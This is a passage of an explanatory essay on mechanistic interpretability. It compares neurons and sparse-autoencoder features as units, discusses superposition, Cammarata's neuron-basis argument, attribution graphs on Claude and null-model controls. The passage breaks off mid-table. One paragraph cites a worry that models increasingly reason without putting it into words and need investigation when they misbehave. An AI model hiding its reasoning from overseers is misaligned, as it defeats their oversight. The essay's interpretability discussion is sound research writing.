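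The hypothesis that features are a network's basic units has the same form. It starts from a small part that occurs throughout the system and explains larger structures by how these parts connect. In their 2025 study of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues introduced features by comparing them to cells, but cautioned that the notion of a feature was still "evolving with improvements to our tools". The notion of a cell also changed as microscopes improved and biologists saw the living contents of what Robert Hooke had seen only as empty walls in dead cork. But the boundaries Hooke saw stayed the same, and in 2025 it wasn't clear that the boundaries of features would too as tools improved.

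### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are the obvious unit to study because engineers build networks out of them and choose how many to include. Researchers began with neurons, and from about 2012 they found many that matched recognisable concepts.

Polysemantic neurons undermined this picture. The best-known one, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether such a neuron might detect something cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If so, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it. The explainer reports that researchers who ran such experiments found that only cats and cars did. The reasoning is sound, but it can rule out only the shared properties that researchers think to test.

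Genetics has a similar phenomenon, called pleiotropy, in which one gene has several seemingly unrelated effects. Olah noted the resemblance in 2021 but did not develop it. A standard example is the inherited disease phenylketonuria, which, if untreated, damages the brain and tends to make hair and skin paler. The gene involved specifies an enzyme that turns the amino acid phenylalanine into another, tyrosine. Without the enzyme, phenylalanine builds up and harms the brain, while the cells that make dark pigment run short of tyrosine. Not every pleiotropic gene can be explained this neatly, but a researcher who took the analogy seriously would have kept the neuron as the unit and looked for a single function behind its various effects.

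Most of the field instead worked from the superposition hypothesis. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* separates two ideas that researchers often confuse. Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, and superposition is only one possible explanation of it. The post describes three ways in which a neuron could be polysemantic without superposition. For instance, a network might give each concept its own perpendicular direction but not align those directions with the neurons. As late as November 2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) defined superposition as a neuron activating on many unrelated concepts. Under that definition, observing polysemanticity would automatically confirm superposition.

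The case for superposition is mathematical, and the example of three concepts sharing two neurons is enough to make it. The network could avoid interference by giving one neuron to each of two concepts and dropping the third, so overlap is useful only when the benefit of representing the third concept outweighs the errors overlap causes.

Let each concept be present at strength 1 with probability *p*, independently of the others, and measure the error by adding up the squared differences between the true strengths and the readings. If the network drops a concept and always treats it as absent, it makes an error of 1 whenever that concept is present, so the average error is *p*. If the three share the plane at 120 degrees, with negative readings set to zero, there is no error when one concept is present alone. When two are present, each reads 0.5, for an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When all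 three are present they cancel out completely, for an error of 3. Exactly two are present with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and all three with probability *p*³, so the average error is

0.5 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3 × *p*³ = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

| Chance that each concept is present | Average error with one concept dropped | Average error with all three overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0165 |
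| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

Overlapping is better whenever *p* is below about 46%, and much better for rare concepts. It also produces neurons that look polysemantic. If the first concept lies along the first neuron's axis, the second neuron's value is 0.87 for the second concept and −0.87 for the third.

Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when concepts are rare. A language model must handle a huge number of rare concepts, such as minor towns and obscure chemicals, so it was reasonable to expect it to learn them too. But the calculation shows only that superposition would be useful for storage, not whether a real network uses it or in which parts.

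### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If concepts overlap, examining neurons one by one is hopeless, and researchers need a way of recovering the hidden directions. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It works in two steps. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The encoder turns it into a much longer list *f*, with one number for each feature:

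*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Gradient descent adjusts all of these to lower the loss

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. They also keep each column of *D* at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

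In the example with three concepts, the second concept alone gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one feature per concept can represent these activations with a single feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. An autoencoder whose features matched the neurons would need "first neuron negative" at strength 0.5 and "second neuron positive" at strength 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty favours the autoencoder with one feature per concept.

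The same penalty can also lead an autoencoder to learn units that the model does not use. Suppose that a language model represents French and law as two perpendicular directions and treats them separately. A French contract activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can use a spare feature to represent "French law", halfway between the other two directions. That feature alone reconstructs the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the third feature because it lowers the penalty, even though nothing in the model corresponds to it.

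### Whether the features are natural units

In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders find the units of a network or only one convenient way of dividing it. Their tests resemble those anyone would apply to cells.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether separately trained autoencoders learn the same features. They trained autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then matched each autoencoder's features with the most similar features in another. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features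 on each input.

Every run used the same language model, so the differences came entirely from the tool. The shared features may still correspond to something definite in the network. The others may also be useful, since there can be more than one accurate way to divide up a network. But nobody could list that model's features the way a biologist can list the cells of a small worm.

The number of features depends on the tool as well. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) described changing this number as a "knob" for the resolution at which researchers saw the model, with more features giving a finer view. But a stronger microscope lens does not turn one cell into five, whereas a larger dictionary (the autoencoder's set of features) can split one feature into several. Olah had wondered in 2021 why features seem to split in larger vision networks,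 but he was comparing different networks. Here the network stays the same and only the dictionary grows.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, examined what happens as dictionaries grow by moving features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some features improved the rebuilt activations, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others could replace features that the smaller one already had. The group then trained an autoencoder on the feature directions of another autoencoder and found that these could often be divided again. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the features of large ones were often compounds, as expected from the sums for French law.

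A unit might still be justified if it is useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets to predict the correct label from a model's activations. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the ordinary activations. The researchers included conditions in which good units ought to help most, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement.

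A rebuilt activation also loses part of the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a language model made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and added "error nodes" to their diagrams to account for whatever the features missed. In one experiment on the original model, they asked Claude to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the activity of its "Texas" features with that of "California" features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A feature can therefore help researchers understand and change what a model is doing even if it isn't a basic unit of the model.

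These results count heavily against the idea that features are like cells. The dictionaries changed with the seed and with their size, and autoencoders can find plausible features even in a network with random weights. Researchers still use features as units. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin extracted 16,384 features from each layer of two small Gemma models and looked for hubs and tightly connected communities, using methods that neuroscientists apply to networks of brain regions. Unlike the number of nerve cells in a brain, the number of features was a setting of the tool, so any result about hubs and communities needs repeating with other dictionaries before it counts as a finding about the model.

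### Cammarata's return to the cat and the car

By then some researchers were looking at neurons again. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. They used neurons to trace circuits, without a second network.

The argument became famous in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a long essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron well known. He now argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible parts. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

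Part of the evidence came from retraining InceptionV1. Hardly any neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but used ordinary design improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would suggest. For example, one car neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in larger versions several neurons for specific kinds replaced it.

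A Chinese news report by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes another experiment. Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypassed this layer, so all the information had to pass through it. The ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to broader features. One detected curves and rings in general, whereas the original network had ten separate detectors for curves at different angles.

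This is a real test of superposition, which seemed to predict a jumble that did not appear. Rare concepts would have made the test harder. In the example above, overlapping stopped being worthwhile once each concept was present about half the time, and curves are common in photographs, though any one spot in a picture may not have one. Superposition should be more useful for a language model that has to store thousands of obscure names.

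Cammarata also reinterpreted the two classic cases. On his account, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. It reportedly also responds to the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels push its activation below zero. If this is right, the earlier experiments missed the shared property because researchers were thinking of objects rather than shapes.

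The other case was a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over several dog detectors. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019 and presented it as the network storing "car" in neurons it mostly used for dogs. For this kind of storage to work, later neurons must be able to recover "car" from the combination. Cammarata now says that none of them do. He says his team traced the signal, switched off connections, and found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. This helps the network recognise both cars and dogs, and the signal goes on to circuits for each.

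The mistake came partly from how researchers had made pictures of what a neuron detects. They had a program alter an image step by step until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars, and the altered images tended to drift towards dogs and stay there. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what made each neuron's activation most negative.

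Researchers had relied heavily on the car and dog circuit as evidence. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit the group had shown, that he never saw another, and that as far as he knows nobody has published one. One example may have seemed enough because the mathematics of superposition was general and clear.

### How many jobs a neuron has

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. The models, the tools and the method of counting all changed between the two results, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement comes from looking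 at neurons more carefully.

It is also hard to say what counts as one job. One Qwen neuron responds to text about the *Titanic*, and an automated tool reported that it had unrelated jobs as well. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier words. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what one counts as a single job, but thinks this matters little. Neurons have an advantage over autoencoder features because everyone who opens the model finds the same neurons, but people may still disagree about how many jobs a neuron does.

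Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to respond to one thing, then to a related thing, then to something related to that. He suggests that one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But a determined reader can connect almost any two things by such a chain. Gamow and Crick each found good reasons why there should be exactly twenty amino acids, and both explanations were wrong. Cammarata's hypothesis is safer because it predicts that the neuron will respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase, which researchers can check by saving copies of the model during training.

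In November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from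 the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog as work for the company's fellowship programme. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. Each neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron becomes active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and both times the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would look polysemantic, and an existing automated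 description of when it activates did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. So even if individual neurons can be interpreted, a piece of knowledge may not correspond to a single neuron.

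In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers gave neurons a practical test much like the earlier one for autoencoder features. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that require training. Neurons take less computation to use than features, since nobody has to train a second network to find them, but these results don't show that neurons predict a model's behaviour better.

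### What remains of superposition

Not everyone accepted the reversal. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several replies that MIT Technology Review gathered. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the larger picture much. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because researchers could label every part of a model without understanding how the parts work together.

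The most detailed challenge was to Goodfire's figure for how few neurons matter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the figure came from one model and left out a group of neurons that is always on. Including that group raised the share of active neurons the model kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, or piece of text, to keep the loss from rising by more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. Even if each part is legible, an account of how the model chose one word would still be enormous. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

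testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but went back to why people wanted interpretability in the first place. They hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in such a situation, and this would be just as true of a feature.

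Part of the dispute could be settled if each side is right about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. She thinks the residual stream needs compression much more, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Correcting that interference would probably gain the network little, in her view.

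There is also a mathematical reason to treat the two places differently. A neuron's rule applies to each neuron separately, so the choice of axes matters. In a simple network that sets negative totals to zero, the pair (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If one first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Because the results differ, the neurons' axes are special in a way that arbitrary directions are not. Adding lists together, as the residual stream does, favors no axes, because the total is the same whether one rotates before or after adding. This doesn't guarantee that each neuron will have a meaning, but it gives researchers a reason to look at neurons first that doesn't depend on biology.

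### What the comparison with cells can explain

Researchers were already interpreting single neurons years before *Zoom In* cited cell theory, so the order of events does not support the idea that they invented features because biology had misled them into expecting cells. They gave up on neurons because of puzzling observations and a mathematical argument about how many directions fit into a space. The autoencoder's penalty does have an ancestor in neuroscience, since Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 that the visual cortex uses a sparse code, but their proposal was a mathematical model of the brain and had nothing to do with cells as units.

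Biological vocabulary can't have decided between the two candidates either, because it suits both. Comparing features with cells made features the unit, while comparing neurons with pleiotropic genes would have kept the neuron as the unit. Cammarata's argument for neurons uses language as biological as anything written for features. He calls InceptionV1 a model organism and compares a developing neuron with a branch that sprouts smaller branches.

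The comparison with cells more plausibly encouraged the belief that there is one basic unit to find. Olah and colleagues, who took Schwann as their precedent, had called features "the fundamental unit". An engineer who takes apart an unfamiliar computer also looks for parts, but would not expect the transistor or the circuit board to be the one basic unit, because each is useful for different questions. Biologists move between genes, cells and organs in the same way. If researchers had kept all of biology in mind, and not only cell theory, they might have been quicker to treat a dictionary's size as a choice that depends on the question. The effect is modest and hard to separate from the ordinary wish for a simple theory.

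Some researchers have since stopped focusing mainly on finding units. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey gave practical reasons, including the need to investigate misbehaving models and the worry that models increasingly do reasoning that they don't put into words.

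## Microscopes, lesions and brain scans: how the metaphor supplies experiments

Whether researchers choose neurons or features as their units, they have to find out what each unit does and how the units work together. Many of their experiments resemble experiments on living things, sometimes deliberately. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes an attempt to build "a kind of AI microscope". The researchers also changed part of Claude's internal state in an experiment they said was inspired by neuroscientists who use electrical or magnetic currents to alter activity in specific parts of the brain.

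| Experiment on living things | Counterpart in a network | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Looking through a microscope | Feature visualisation: collecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly | A microscope forms an image of the cell, but a visualisation shows inputs, and somebody has to guess what they have in common |
| Mapping the wiring of a brain | Attribution graph | A wiring diagram covers everything the animal does, but a graph covers one prompt |
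| Lesion or gene knockout | Ablation: switching a part off | Researchers can restore the part and run the same prompt again |
| Electrical stimulation | Steering: raising or replacing an activation | Researchers can choose the exact value |

Anthropic's statement is direct evidence that the idea for an experiment came from neuroscience. The evidence is weaker for ablation. The word comes from surgery, but mechanics also disconnect parts to see what stops working, and a programmer who changes a variable in a running program is doing something close to steering. Interpretability researchers would probably have thought of these experiments without biology, but biologists have used them for much longer and know more about how the results can mislead.

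*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends many more neuroscience methods to interpretability researchers. It also recommends that they specify which of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels a result belongs to. At the computational level, a cash register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it may use decimal or binary numbers and carry digits from one column to the next. At the implementation level, it may have gears or silicon chips. Cutting a wire may stop the register from adding, but that doesn't show whether it was using binary numbers.

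### From Dallas to Austin

The attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 combine all four experiments. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail. In the simplest example, the team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to finish a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

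To find out, the team first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the model's neurons. It leaves in place the attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input. Each feature in the cross-layer version reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token.

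The imitation had an average error of about 22% by the team's measure, so for each prompt they added error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed. They also fixed the attention layers to behave as they had when Claude itself processed the prompt. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller model without the corrections, it chose the same next token as the original in only about half the cases, excluding tokens that the original could easily predict.

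With attention fixed, the team could calculate how much each feature directly influenced another:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The sum of the influences on a feature determines whether it becomes active. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has three inputs (the numbers are invented). A "Texas" feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total is 3.5, and more than half comes from "Texas". Nobody can trace the error node's 0.3 any further back, because error nodes have no inputs.

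Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The team used a program to prune the nodes and connections that contributed little to the answer. Pruning typically removed about nine-tenths of the nodes but reduced the share of the behaviour the graph explained by only 20%.

The researchers then grouped the remaining features by hand. One of the Texas features, for example, responded to text about law and government in the state, but the legal side was irrelevant here, so they put the feature in a "Texas" group with the others. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method they tested could produce all the groups they needed. The finished diagram had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" both led towards "say Austin".

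This account described the replacement model, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude. The team tested it in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. This goes further than ablation, because a feature's activation is normally zero or positive. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited "capital", "say a capital" became weaker and "Texas" hardly changed. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

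The last test was the swap that changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". The team found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. They repeated the swap with other places and sometimes had to activate the features more strongly for those that weren't US states, perhaps because those features fitted less naturally into the circuit.

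The swap is better evidence than the inhibition, because damage to almost any part of a model can make it give a wrong answer, but few explanations predict that it will give the capital of California. So Claude seems to use an intermediate step about the state. However, the graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this arrangement to a coherent feedforward loop, a wiring pattern common in cells. One such loop helps a bacterium ignore brief bursts of sugar by delaying its response. The delay depends on the time a protein takes to build up and on a gene that needs two signals at once. In Claude's graph, the contributions of the two paths add together and no substance has to build up, so the shared wiring pattern doesn't mean that the loop does the same job in both systems.

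### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave useful insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Holding the attention layers fixed makes the calculation possible but hides how the model selects which earlier words to use. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found the right word. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Anthropic's researchers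 later extended the method to cover attention.

Error nodes can also leave a response unexplained. When the team gave Claude a request for malicious software in jumbled spelling, almost all the nodes for the jumbled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though the model's answer may depend on one feature suppressing another.

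The choice of units also causes trouble. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature covered only some of the contexts. Researchers can work around this by grouping features by hand, but the diagram then depends on their judgement about which features belong together.

The main limitation for experiments is that two systems can give the same output by different means. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects, which were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The published interventions were also coarse, since the team usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers where the effect was strongest. Some agreement was guaranteed, because the procedure held part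 of the network at the values the graph implied. For this reason, the team gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as from Austin to Sacramento.

### A radio and a games console

Lazebnik (2002), a biologist who studied how cells die, satirised his field in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* by imagining biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with their usual methods. The researchers buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them finds a wire without which the music stops. It leads to a long metal object, evidently the aerial, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student elsewhere finds a graphite object that the radio can't do without, names it the Really Important Component, and shows that the metal one is unnecessary. The two laboratories argue until somebody finds a switch that determines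 which of the two objects the radio needs.

Every experiment in the story gives a correct result. The two laboratories disagree because each tested whether the radio needs a part at one setting of the switch, then treated the result as a measure of the part's importance in general. An ablation on one set of prompts has the same weakness, since a part that makes no difference on those prompts may be essential on others.

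Lazebnik's radio also had tunable components. If several were out of tune, the radio would fail even though every part was present, looked normal and was connected correctly. He doubted that his biologists could ever repair such a radio. A neural network consists almost entirely of tuned components, because training adjusts its weights. Ablation shows that a part matters, but not what its weights compute.

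Lazebnik thought biologists needed a more precise language. An engineer's diagram of a radio gives the capacitance of each capacitor and leaves out its colour, and any engineer can use it to calculate what the radio will do. Attribution graphs partly meet this standard, because every connection has a number and the numbers add up by a fixed rule. But a person writes labels such as "say a capital" in ordinary words after looking at examples, and these labels can be wrong.

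When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they found many mistakes in the labels they had given features based on ordinary text. They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly what it responded to. One feature they had thought stood for any sum ending in 5 responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They concluded that labels for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal, were probably much worse.

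Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's thought experiment into a real one. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical chip. Another team had photographed the 6502 through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

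Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not to others. These transistors perform simple functions, such as adding digits, that are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might still conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*, a conclusion Jonas and Kording called "grossly misleading".

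The other methods they borrowed from neuroscience did little better. They compared each transistor's rate of switching on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors switched on much more often at a certain brightness, as some nerve cells do, although the ones shown in the paper had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method that reduces thousands of recordings to a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it gave them little insight into how the chip processes information.

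The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip, about 1.5 gigabytes of data for every second of simulation, and the power to change anything. They still did not learn what an engineering student learns from a textbook, which is how transistors form adders and registers and how these carry out instructions. Pointing out that researchers can see everything inside a neural network is therefore not enough to answer doubts about interpretability.

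Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to neural networks. They also thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Studying one kind of task in a language model comes close to this. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features handles the last digits and another handles the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the model gave 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model gave 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into such numbers.

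### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed related to the emotions in the pictures. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will produce about 50 false alarms.

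*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its simplest example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found several patterns of activation that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

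The paper acknowledges that the correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of tests, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. A random network still turns each word into its own consistent list of numbers, so a probe can learn which lists tend to appear in bad reviews. The information was already in the sentences, and the network preserved some of it without having learned anything about sentiment.

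The remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see whether the trained one does better. If a researcher tries *B* random networks, and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained one, the chance of getting such a result from a random network is estimated as

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*)

When none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, *p* is 1/21 (about 0.048), just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

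In a larger test with 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. Another trained model passed this control when the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from its activations. The vectors for the words in the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The control therefore separates what the model has learned from what was already in its input.

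Random weights are only one kind of null model, and the paper proposes several others. Each helps to answer a different question.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The same network with all its weights random | Would the design of the network and the text be enough? |
| The same network with one block of layers random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The activations of one layer after a random rotation | Do the particular neurons or directions matter? |
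| The correct labels in random order | Could the method find a pattern in anything? |
| A copy of the network from partway through training | Did the mechanism appear only later? |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, and the researchers tested whether it could use each description to recognise the words that activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. To check that the test could produce low scores, they also gave each occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers, and the scores fell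 almost to chance.

The features themselves differed between the random and trained networks. Most features in the random networks responded to one word or a few, however deep the layer, while those in later layers of the trained networks were less tied to particular words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore concluded only that one can't tell from a high score whether a network learned its features, not that autoencoder features are meaningless. The random copies of the smallest models also scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of chess had found clear differences between trained and random networks. How well the scores work seems to depend on the size of the model and the kind of data.

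*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such failures into four kinds:

- Estimation error, when a result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction.
- Misspecification, when even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability, when several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, as when researchers show that a probe can read a property and conclude that the network computes it.

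Larger samples and better statistics reduce estimation error, and null models catch many of the mismatches, but none of these lets researchers choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The paper describes this ambiguity as the deepest of the four problems, and redundancy is one of its main causes.

### Why removing a part can change nothing

The paper's example is a network with one input that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1, so the output always equals the input.

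| Intervention | Output when the input is 0 | Output when the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
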